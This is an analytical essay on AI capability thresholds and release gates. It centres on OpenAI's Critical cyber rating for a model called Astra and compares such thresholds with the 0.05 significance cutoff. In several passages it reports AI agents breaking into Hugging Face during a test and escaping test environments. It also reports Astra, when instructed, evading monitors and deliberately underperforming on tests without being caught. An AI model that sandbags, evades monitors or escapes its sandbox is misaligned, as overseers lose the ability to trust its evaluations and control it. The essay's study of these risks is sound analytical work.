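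Besides the threshold, the slowdown was also a response to a recent break-in. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards for the test and later concluded that those safeguards would have prevented the break-in.

After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to make its systems more secure. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. Without the incident, the finding about Astra might have caused a much shorter interruption, or OpenAI might have found its security weaknesses later and needed just as long to fix them.

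The finding itself did lead to some new requirements. OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also left a significant number of Astra projects on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

Axios suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading developer to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks. It contrasted this with Anthropic, which in February dropped a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's ability to control them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, questioned whether the caution had come in time. She noted that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, and that such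 failures were more serious with a model near the Critical threshold.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, gives the evidence in detail.

Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI suspected that the result was inflated because Astra might have memorized some of the flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws that became known more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

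OpenAI also made 22 challenges from software similar to some of its own internal systems. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. These scores show a large improvement, but reaching a Critical rating from them takes judgment. OpenAI's account of the cyber tests gives no indicative thresholds, though its account of the biology tests does.

The most direct evidence came from experiments on real software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both well defended, and asked it to find unknown flaws and use them to take control. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realized that this version lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to try again on that release, and it succeeded in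 another 12 hours. It took control of the operating system core within 12 hours.

Experts can let a model attack real software on isolated machines, then report the flaws to its maintainers. No comparable experiment is possible for biological weapons, so a developer assessing biological risk has to rely on quizzes, tests with harmless organisms and estimates of how much harder making a real weapon would be. This difference helps explain why OpenAI could reach a firm finding in cybersecurity but not in biology.

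Even so, the evidence was not conclusive. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but the expert-led tests covered a browser and an operating system. In separate tests by Irregular, a security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

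Seven challenges are too few to support a firm conclusion. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each challenge would still fail all seven about 6% of the time. Irregular's experts might also have defined "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI's did. A company that wanted to avoid a higher rating could have used these results to argue that Astra was only High. OpenAI gave more weight to what Astra had done to the browser and the operating system.

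But a Critical rating may also benefit OpenAI commercially. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees sales of AI for cyber defence as a crucial source of revenue. Announcing that a model can find flaws in well-protected software may attract cyber defence customers.

### Release with restrictions

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The company's leadership made the decision after its internal Safety Advisory Group gave a recommendation based on a report about the safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating.

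At first, only a small group of testers could use the strongest cyber functions. OpenAI planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted people and organizations doing defensive work. On a test that required writing programs to demonstrate security flaws, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks under the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, had already shown this division, going from 5% to 90% on the same test. For Astra, OpenAI started with a smaller group and added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. The monitor can stop a task automatically, which could interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from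 fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

In April, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It released a safer version more widely in June.

OpenAI had considerable evidence that Astra's safeguards were better than Sol's. On a set of cyber requests designed to trick models into helping, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%, before any filters were applied. Using automated attacks, OpenAI found new ways around the safeguards and then tried to block them. Four outside organizations found no workarounds that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

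But OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told Astra to hide what it was doing, it could sometimes evade monitors, including some that OpenAI uses internally. The UK government's AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing whether it evades monitors while carrying out tasks. OpenAI's standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so its leaders had to decide whether this uncertainty was acceptable.

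### Thresholds that OpenAI ruled out

OpenAI found that Astra was below the Critical threshold in biology and below the High threshold for AI research. These conclusions are harder to check than the cyber finding because they depend on what the model failed to do.

The biology results show how much can depend on scoring. OpenAI uses four tests for the High threshold and bases its indicative thresholds on how well human experts do. Astra refused many of the questions, so the company also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a success.

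| Test for the High threshold in biology | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

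Astra passed three of the four thresholds by the cautious method and two by the ordinary one. On the 60-question test of hands-on knowledge, it got 38 right, and counting refusals as correct added 16. Excluding the refusals would give 38 out of 44, or 86%, still above the threshold. OpenAI may retire this test and the one on unpublished protocols because models are nearing the limit of what the tests can measure. Astra would then be above the threshold on one of the two remaining tests and below it on the other. Treating Astra as High was a sensible response to these mixed results.

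OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns help for experts developing new biological threats. Astra was below the indicative threshold on all four current tests for it. OpenAI had just introduced three of these tests and acknowledged that their thresholds were difficult to set. It based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and expects to change them as it learns more.

The threshold for AI research is even more a matter of judgment. A model is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and no test measures this directly. One of the five tests OpenAI used consists of 41 bugs from its own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78%, which corresponds to 32 bugs. OpenAI reported that this was below its indicative threshold, but a 95% interval for 32 out of 41 runs from about 63% to 88%.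 Unless the indicative threshold is above 88%, the score alone does not rule out that Astra's true success rate reaches it.

A model can also fail a test on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests of dangerous knowledge and software engineering, and to hide it. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes on the knowledge test and none on the engineering test. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried this covertly.

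These experiments do not show that Astra underperformed without being told to. But the possibility of such underperformance weakens a finding that a model is below a threshold much more than a finding that it is above one. Astra could pretend to be unable to fix a bug, but it could not have broken into the browser by pretending. OpenAI may well be right that Astra falls short of High in AI research, but outsiders have to trust its staff's view of their own work more for that rating than for the cyber rating.

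### Anthropic delays a model without citing a threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay to a frontier model to strengthen its safeguards. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company was concerned that, without better protections, the model was more likely to be misused or to take unauthorized actions such as hacking. Johnson does not mention a capability threshold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that AI development had become so dangerous that companies needed to slow down enough to manage it safely. He presented Anthropic's voluntary steps as evidence that it believed in the principles he proposed for AI legislation.

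Johnson quotes Amodei's warning that Anthropic might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." Amodei's examples of costly delays include pausing the general release of new frontier models because the misuse filters were not yet good enough for more capable models, and limiting internal use of one model while the company improved monitoring.

Anthropic based these decisions on whether the safeguards were ready, so it could act without first establishing that a model had crossed a capability threshold. The disadvantage is that "satisfied" is even vaguer than OpenAI's Critical threshold. Outsiders can compare OpenAI's evidence about Astra with the published, if imprecise, description of Critical, but in January they will have little basis for judging whether Anthropic has made enough progress.

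### Did crossing a threshold stop a release?

No developer withheld a model from the public because of the threshold findings described here. Anthropic released Opus 4, and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, with extra safeguards and without establishing that the models had crossed a threshold. OpenAI also released Astra with extra safeguards for biology without establishing that it had crossed the biology threshold. Astra's cyber rating is the only case here in which a developer concluded that a model had reached the threshold, and that rating also began as "cannot rule out."

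Thresholds have mostly affected the terms of release, leading to filters, monitoring, better protection of weights and limits on who could use certain functions. Astra is the clearest case in which a threshold also caused delay, though the Hugging Face incident makes it hard to say how much. For Opus 4, early preparation meant that the safeguards were ready at launch, as they should be when a developer anticipates reaching a threshold.

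Thresholds may have stopped some models that are missing from the public record. Developers publish system cards for models they release, but a company that abandons or postpones a model because it cannot make it safe enough may never announce the decision. Journals that publish mostly significant results give readers a distorted picture of the research in a similar way.

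## Where does the analogy fail because release is a choice?

A statistician can report an ambiguous trial's p-value and interval and leave the question open. But OpenAI's leaders had to either release Astra or hold it back, knowing that its cyber abilities were Critical, that its safeguards had improved and that it could sometimes evade monitors.

The strongest objection to comparing capability thresholds with the 0.05 cutoff starts from the difference between belief and action. People can hold a belief by degrees, so sorting evidence into two categories discards information for no good reason, but many actions are all-or-nothing. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) gives the example of skating on a frozen lake. Someone who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break can bet on it at exactly those odds, but if they skate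 and the ice breaks, they can't get only one-fifth wet.

### Tests as rules for action

Neyman and Pearson, the founders of hypothesis testing, would have had some sympathy with this objection. In *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they doubted that any test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence that a particular hypothesis was true or false. They looked instead for rules of behaviour, such as rejecting a hypothesis if a quantity calculated from the data is over a fixed limit and accepting it otherwise. Such a rule does not show whether any one verdict is correct, but people who follow a good rule can expect that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong."

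*The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory* (Birnbaum, 1977) gives as the usual example a lamp manufacturer who tests a sample from a batch and then decides whether to put the batch on the market. This decision is much closer to a release gate than a psychology experiment is.

Neyman and Pearson thought the right balance between the two errors varied from case to case. They compared the problem to a criminal court, where the relative harm of convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views. The investigator could use mathematics to control the two errors but had to decide how to balance them. Treating tests as rules for action therefore does not justify using a threshold of 0.05 everywhere.

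The lamp manufacturer also has the advantage of shipping many batches, so its mistakes average out. An AI developer releases only a few frontier models a year, and one mistake could do more harm than all its good decisions prevent. Its release rule therefore has to account for how bad each error would be as well as how often errors occur.

The statistician John Tukey distinguished decisions from conclusions in a 1955 talk, published in 1960 as "Conclusions vs decisions". As Lakens (2022) explains in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, a decision in Tukey's sense means acting for the present as if something were true. Decisions need not be consistent with one another. Lakens imagines someone who buys a train ticket for a holiday in three months and also takes out life insurance in case they die tomorrow. A conclusion is a statement that scientists accept until unusually strong evidence goes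 against it, and they should reach it without considering the consequences.

Tukey inferred that someone who only has to make a decision does not need to keep the probability of error low. *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions* (Esarey 2013) quotes a passage about a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. An even bet of $1 on heads loses 40% of the time but gains 20 cents on average, so a gambler should keep making it. By contrast, a scientist whose published conclusions were wrong 40% of the time would be of little use. Tukey suspected that the 5% and 1% significance levels in Neyman and Pearson's theory were left over from the older practice of drawing conclusions.

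Esarey doubts that conclusions and decisions can be separated so cleanly, because the two kinds of test are mathematically identical in practice and choosing how to draw a conclusion is itself a decision. But the distinction does clarify what developers' ratings mean, since a conclusion and a decision can look the same in a table of ratings. OpenAI was reporting a conclusion when it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, whereas its High rating of ChatGPT agent for biology, made without definitive evidence, was a decision to act as if the model were dangerous.

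### Why a yes-or-no act needs a graded belief

In *The Fallacy of the Null-Hypothesis Significance Test* (1960), the psychologist William Rozeboom objected that nobody can accept or reject a hypothesis the way they would a piece of pie. Belief is a matter of degree, and the evidence should determine the degree. He imagines a gambler who is always completely sure that a horse will either win or lose. The gambler soon goes broke, because he accepts terrible odds on horses he is sure will win and refuses excellent odds on horses he is sure will lose.

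This example answers part of the objection. A gambler at a racetrack can only take or leave the odds on offer, but to choose well he needs to judge how likely a horse is to win. Similarly, having to either release a model or hold it back doesn't give a developer reason to believe that the model is simply dangerous or simply safe.

Rozeboom added that the usual significance test fails even as a way of making decisions, because it ignores how good or bad each outcome would be. McShane and colleagues agree, though they allow that thresholds "of a non-statistical variety" may sometimes be useful for regulatory, policy and business decisions. That concession covers their mailing firm's profit cutoff, but not a rule that lets a p-value decide or, by extension, one that lets a test score decide while ignoring the stakes.

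### What cutoff does the decision need?

*Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) accounts for the stakes by assigning a loss to each combination of a decision and a true state of the world. The simplest case assigns a loss of 0 to every correct decision and 1 to every wrong one. Under those losses, a developer should treat a model as dangerous if the probability of danger is over 50%.

Overlooking a dangerous model is usually much worse than protecting a harmless one. Suppose that safeguards cost C, whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous, and that a dangerous model without them causes a loss of L. Assume for now that the safeguards work perfectly. If the probability that the model is dangerous is p, the expected cost is C with safeguards and pL without them. The developer should therefore apply the safeguards when pL is greater than C, which means when

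p > C/L

Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million (C) and would prevent a loss of $1 billion (L). L is 100 times C, so the cutoff is a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. A model with a 5% chance of being dangerous has an expected loss of $50 million, five times the cost of the safeguards. The developer should treat it as dangerous despite being 95% sure that it is safe. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the loss, the cutoff doubles to 2%, and the developer should still apply them.

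The precautionary ratings for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent follow this logic. Critics could argue that the companies overestimated the danger or underestimated the downsides of caution, but the lack of definitive evidence is not a good objection by itself.

The 1% here is the probability that the model is dangerous given the evidence, so it is a different kind of number from a p-value. To turn it into a test cutoff, the developer needs to know the typical scores of dangerous and harmless models, and how likely its model was to be dangerous before the test. Take the 50-task test from earlier and suppose harmless models succeed at 40% of such tasks and dangerous ones at 60%. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance its model is dangerous.

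A score of 25 is equally likely from either kind of model, so it leaves the probability at 10%. Each additional success multiplies the odds of danger by 2.25, and each one fewer divides them by the same amount. A score of 24 therefore gives a probability of 4.7%, 23 gives 2.1%, and 22 gives just under 1%. The right test cutoff depends on the stakes:

| Loss from an unprotected dangerous model | Apply safeguards if the probability of danger exceeds | Lowest score that calls for safeguards |
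|---|---|---|
| 2C | 50% | 28 |
| 20C | 5% | 25 |
| 100C | 1% | 23 |
| 1,000C | 0.1% | 20 |

A developer that instead kept its false-alarm rate under 5%, as researchers conventionally do, would have to set its cutoff at 27. It would then raise false alarms on 3% of harmless models but miss 16% of dangerous ones. With a cutoff of 23, it would raise false alarms on 23% of harmless models and miss 1.6% of dangerous ones. If L is 100C, the expected cost per model would be about 1.7C with the cutoff of 27 and about 0.5C with the cutoff of 23. Protecting every model without testing would cost C per model, which is less than the expected cost with the conventional cutoff.

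Medicine has a similar problem. A considerable literature advises doctors to adopt a new treatment only if a trial rejects the null hypothesis, usually with error rates of 5% for false alarms and 20% for misses. In *Statistical Inference for Statistical Decisions*, Manski (2019) reports that he and Aleksey Tetenov found such tests generally unsatisfactory for choosing treatments. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) explains that every rule for choosing between two actions from data is equivalent to some hypothesis test, so the yes-or-no form is not at fault. The problem lies in setting the error rates by convention instead of justifying them, as Lakens and colleagues urged.

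### What if nobody knows the probability?

Nobody can estimate p or L precisely, but some of this uncertainty doesn't affect the decision. If reasonable people put L anywhere between 20C and 1,000C, their cutoffs run from 5% down to 0.1%, and they would disagree only about models whose chance of being dangerous falls in that range. They would all protect a model with a 10% chance of being dangerous and leave one with a 0.01% chance unprotected.

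Decision theorists have also proposed rules that don't use p. Wald's minimax rule is to choose the action with the least bad worst case. The worst case is L without safeguards and C with them. A developer with no test data should therefore apply safeguards whenever L is greater than C, however unlikely the danger is. The rule would require bioweapons filters even on a chess program, unless the developer had first declared the danger impossible. Jeffrey calls the rule a counsel of extreme pessimism. He accepts that maximum caution is sometimes wise, but says that nobody has explained when.

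Manski prefers to minimize the largest possible regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best action would have. Protecting a harmless model has a regret of C, and leaving a dangerous one unprotected has a regret of L − C. On the 50-task test, with L at 100C, this rule puts the cutoff at 21, close to the 23 that came from assuming a 10% chance of danger. The agreement is encouraging, but both cutoffs assume that harmless models succeed at 40% of tasks and dangerous ones at 60%, and poor elicitation could make those rates badly wrong.

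A developer can also respond to uncertainty by running more tests, which are more valuable when the model is close to the cutoff. With L at 100C and p at 1%, the developer expects to lose C with or without safeguards. A perfect test would let it pay for safeguards only in the 1% of cases where they are necessary, so the test would be worth up to 0.99C. If p were 0.01%, the same test would be worth less than 0.01C. If an OpenAI panel asks for months of expert study of a borderline model, the study may be worth the money, provided the delay itself doesn't cost too much.

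### When the action should be graded too

So far the developer has had two options, full safeguards or none. Real developers have many options in between.

Suppose the developer can buy any share s of full protection, from 0 to 1, which removes the same share of the expected loss. The first measures are often the cheapest. Blocking a request for step-by-step instructions to make a nerve agent inconveniences almost nobody, but blocking every ambiguous question about viruses would obstruct many legitimate biologists. One simple way to represent this is a cost of C times s<sup>2</sup>, so that half of full protection costs only a quarter as much. The total expected cost is then

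Cs<sup>2</sup> + (1 − s)pL

A little more protection costs 2Cs per unit and saves pL per unit. The total cost is lowest where these are equal, at s = pL/2C, or at full protection (s = 1) if pL/2C is more than 1.

With L at 100C and p at 1%, the best share is one half. Safeguards then cost 0.25C and the remaining expected loss is 0.5C, for a total of 0.75C. Full protection and no protection would each total C. The best share rises steadily with p, from a quarter at 0.5% to full protection at 2%, whereas a developer with only two options would jump from no safeguards to all of them at 1%.

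The result depends on how the cost rises with s. If protection costs C times s, each unit costs the same and reduces the expected loss by the same amount, so if the first unit is worth buying, all the others are too. The developer should then buy full protection when p is above C/L and none when it is below, as before.

If protection has a set-up cost, it can be rational to combine a sharp threshold for starting with a sliding scale afterwards. Suppose the developer has to spend 0.25C on a monitoring system before it gets any protection, and Cs<sup>2</sup> after that. It should do nothing until p reaches 1%, then jump to half protection and increase it gradually as p rises to 2%.

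Developers can often grade access, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cyber functions. Publishing a model's weights is much closer to a binary choice, because the developer cannot recall the copies. Where access can be graded, a single release gate has the same fault as the 0.05 cutoff, because it treats a model that needs moderate protection as though it needed full protection or none.

### Does accepting a hypothesis already involve values?

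These calculations give evaluators the job of estimating p and somebody else the job of supplying C and L. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot keep out of the second job. He reasoned that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, scientists who accept or reject hypotheses must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

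Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He was even more interested in whether they had consciously asked themselves how sure they needed to be.

Jeffrey agreed that the choice of a standard depends on values, and concluded that scientists should therefore not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a test suggests that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The evidence might be good enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. Any single verdict would be wrong for one of them. If the scientist instead gives both of them the probability that the batch contains no active virus, each can make the right decision.

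Developers' capability findings have the same defect as the single verdict on the vaccine. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of being dangerous and causing a large loss. A filter that would prevent the loss costs 1% as much as the loss itself, so it is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1%. Withholding the model for six months would also prevent the loss but would cost 20% as much, so it is worthwhile only above 20%, even if no filter is available. At 3%, the developer should therefore use the filter but not withhold the model. A finding of "threshold reached" suggests too much caution about release, while "threshold not reached" suggests too little about filtering.

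Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists should just report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that his view faced great, perhaps fatal, difficulties. The view required a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. It also bore no resemblance to ordinary science, in which textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities.

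AI evaluators' experience partly supports Rudner. Before estimating p, they have to choose how long to spend on elicitation and how to treat refusals. On OpenAI's test of hands-on biological knowledge, the treatment of refusals determined whether Astra was over the indicative threshold. Someone who is more worried about missing a dangerous model has a reason to count refusals as successes. Steele defends a version of Rudner's conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, arguing that scientists who advise policymakers have to make value judgments for deep-seated practical reasons.

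But these choices are a reason to disclose more, as OpenAI did by publishing both scores. Readers who disagree with one method can use the other. Publishing only a verdict would have made OpenAI's value judgments much harder to find without making them less influential.

Manski notes that data analysts often work separately from decision makers, who see only what the analysts report. Suppose a developer thinks L is 100C and announces only that a model scored below its cutoff of 23 on the 50-task test. A government that thinks L is 1,000C would want safeguards on any model that scored 20 or more, but it cannot tell from the announcement whether the model scored 22 or 12. If the developer reported the score, each could apply its own cutoff.

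### Who should decide what counts as an acceptable risk?

Neyman and Pearson left the investigator to balance the two kinds of error, which is reasonable when the investigator bears most of the consequences. An AI developer pays much of the cost of safeguards, in computing, staff and lost sales, but other people would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe.

Suppose a developer counts only the 5% of the loss it expects to bear itself, through lawsuits and damage to its business. If L is 100C, the developer counts only 5C, so its cutoff rises from 1% to 20%. It would not protect a model that had a 10% chance of being dangerous, even if it tested the model well, reported p honestly and did the arithmetic correctly.

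Outsiders also bear some of the burden of safeguards, since limits like those on Astra's cyber functions hinder defenders as well as attackers. A developer that fears blame for a disaster more than it values defenders' work could restrict a model too much. The public therefore has an interest in both C and L, and the developer's own accounts are a poor guide to either.

Other industries set some of these limits in public. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of nuclear power in the UK, where a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Frontier AI developers more often express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, which use words such as "significantly" and leave implicit how much harm is tolerable and how likely it may be.

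AI developers could not calculate a risk per model-year nearly as confidently as nuclear engineers calculate theirs, so copying the nuclear limits would not settle many cases. It would still force a company to state how much risk it was prepared to impose on other people. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% for consulting the public or regulators about this, because it found no evidence that the company had asked either. OpenAI may have held discussions that its documents don't mention, but outsiders cannot tell from the framework whose view of acceptable risk it adopts.

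Competition makes the problem worse. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, many organizations now judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to some baseline. This is reasonable, because if a competitor already offers the same dangerous help without safeguards, a developer's own safeguards will prevent little harm.

But two competitors can each reason this way about the other. Suppose their models offer the same help, there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous, and the loss L if it is dangerous would be 100 times C, the cost of safeguards on one model. Safeguards on only one model would prevent nothing, because attackers would use the other. Safeguards on both would cost 2C and prevent an expected loss of 5C. Both models should therefore have safeguards, even though each company is right that protecting its model alone would be a waste. If the companies also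 keep updating their baselines to include each other's latest releases, total risk can grow a great deal without any one release adding much.

A regulator could solve this by requiring safeguards from both companies, which neither company can require of the other. It could also count losses that the companies would not have to pay for. A national government would still not represent everyone at risk, since a pandemic would spread beyond its borders.

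### What a yes-or-no decision does not justify

On the 50-task test with L at 100C, a developer should release a model without extra safeguards if it scores 22 and add them if it scores 23. Critics of the 0.05 cutoff have no good objection to this line, because the developer has to draw one somewhere and the stakes give it a reason to draw it there.

Critics of a single cutoff would have a good objection if the developer told the public that the model just under the cutoff was safe. That model has a 0.97% chance of being dangerous, and its expected loss is 0.97C, almost the full price of the safeguards, C. Of the models a developer releases without safeguards, those just under a well-chosen cutoff have the highest expected loss.

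The developer should also record how close the decision was. If somebody later finds a better way of prompting the first model, one more success out of 50 would change the decision. Staff who know that it scored 22 can see this at once. If their files record only that the model was "below the threshold", they have no reason to look at it again.

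## Does a line fixed in advance discipline developers or distort their judgment?

On the 50-task test, a developer could set its cutoff of 23 before testing a model, or it could see the score first and then decide. A developer with good judgment and nothing to gain would do at least as well by waiting, because it would know more. But by the time a real company sees the score, it may have spent heavily on the model, promised it to customers and watched a competitor release something similar. The case for fixing a line in advance is that people judge worse under that kind of pressure.

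### What a fixed line can do

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow compared the two approaches in "Rules Versus Standards" (1992). Under a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, drivers know beforehand what they may do. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, a court decides afterwards. Rules take more effort to write, since somebody has to work out the right speed in advance, but less effort to follow and enforce. Kaplow concluded that rules suit conduct that is frequent and similar, while standards suit conduct that is rare or varied.

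Only a few frontier models appear each year, and each differs from the last, so this reasoning seems to favour standards. OpenAI has moved towards them. Its first framework, which Karnofsky quotes in his 2024 paper on if-then commitments, allowed it to deploy only models that it rated "medium" or below after safeguards. Its current framework uses a standard, which is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. But a driver's speed is judged excessive or not by a court, while a developer that applies a standard to its own model is judging itself. The developer may therefore do better with a rule that would otherwise be too crude.

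Karnofsky gives an example of a rule for models that could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps over 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months. Under this rule, a developer should not deploy or even store such a model until the developer can block the dangerous advice and keep the weights from terrorists. A company that accepts the rule can estimate when its models will reach the line and work backwards to decide when to hire security staff. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic saying that several of its teams had to greatly expand hiring to have a reasonable chance of being ready.

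A fixed line also makes lapses visible. After a year under its first policy, Anthropic published a list of its own lapses. It had finished some tests late, failed to measure its buffer, and replaced the specified tests of autonomy with ones it thought were better. Some evaluations had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. If the policy had only promised careful testing, few of them would have counted as lapses.

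Lines can also help people coordinate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York City if they had not agreed on a place. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station. The booth had no special merit except that each person expected the other to think of it. Schelling thought limits in war could work the same way. Enemies could settle on using no poison gas without negotiating, whereas agreeing to use only some would raise questions about how much, where and in what circumstances.

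A capability threshold could give rival companies and governments a shared point for action, even if its exact position were arbitrary. But they would have to recognize a crossing, and "significantly help" is a matter of degree, more like a limit of "some gas" than "no gas". Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic and led the 2026 rewrite of its policy, wrote in February 2026 that he had been mistaken to imagine a single risk line. He had hoped that models would cross it early enough for companies to avoid imposing serious risk, but late enough for the crossing to persuade governments to act.

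Karnofsky still thinks the old policy changed what Anthropic did. Without it, he says, the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. The filters against jailbreaks needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal gave those teams a reason to cooperate. He is less sure the policy helped security, where he suspects that focusing on theft of the model weights drew effort away from duller improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, so readers may want to discount his praise, though not his criticism.

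### Why results cluster just past the 0.05 cutoff

There is better evidence about how a cutoff distorts judgment in research. Abel Brodeur and three colleagues (2016) collected about 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just under 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance. The surplus made up 10% to 20% of the results that only just met the cutoff.

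Journals' preference for significant results could explain a general shortage of high p-values, but not this pattern. Brodeur and his colleagues concluded that researchers with a disappointing result had tried other analyses until one passed. In 2020 Brodeur, Nikolai Cook and Anthony Heyes found that the problem was much worse in studies using instrumental variables than in randomized trials. Instrumental variables, a way to infer causes without an experiment, leave researchers with many debatable choices.

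Evaluations of AI models also involve many choices, including which prompts and tools to use and how to count refusals. Suppose a model is exactly at a threshold, and staff can defend three different analyses of its ability. If the analyses are independent and each is equally likely to put the model above or below the line, there is a seven-in-eight chance that at least one will put it below. A company that chooses its analysis after seeing all three results can therefore usually find one that clears the model.

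Researchers usually want to cross the 0.05 line because journals prefer significant findings, and journals therefore publish exaggerated effects. Developers usually want to stay below their thresholds because crossing one brings costs and delay, which gives them a reason to understate what their models can do. Understatement is also harder to detect, because a developer can keep a model under the threshold by doing less, such as spending a week on elicitation instead of a month, while a researcher has to do extra work to push a result over the line.

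Nobody can yet test whether developers' results cluster just below their thresholds, because there are too few models. Without any bias, close results should fall on each side of the threshold about equally often. Even if 60% of them fell below it, an investigator would need about 150 close results to have an 80% chance of detecting the imbalance. Each developer assesses only a few frontier models a year, most results are not close to the threshold, and developers do not always publish both the score and the threshold.

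Developers sometimes resolve doubt against their own interest, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their precautionary ratings in biology. But in those cases they were able to put the safeguards in place. The temptation to resolve doubt in their own favor is probably strongest where crossing a threshold would hurt them most.

### When admitting a crossing is expensive

Karnofsky described such a case in February. He understood Anthropic's higher thresholds for weapons and AI research to require protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, with little benefit to the public that he could see. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked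 the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

GovAI treats this as a perverse incentive that could mislead outsiders about the risk. It points out that the old policy's escape clause would have created another. The clause let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor's model reached the same thresholds without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. Anthropic would have had a reason to argue that its contribution was small even when it was large.

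But any burdensome rule creates this kind of pressure. A factory owner who has to shut down when emissions pass a legal limit has a reason to cheat on the measurements. Governments usually keep the limit and send an inspector. Karnofsky wants outside reviewers too, but he thinks it is hard to find any with enough expertise and no connection to Anthropic. GovAI replies that the company could do more to help create them, for instance by promising to work with them.

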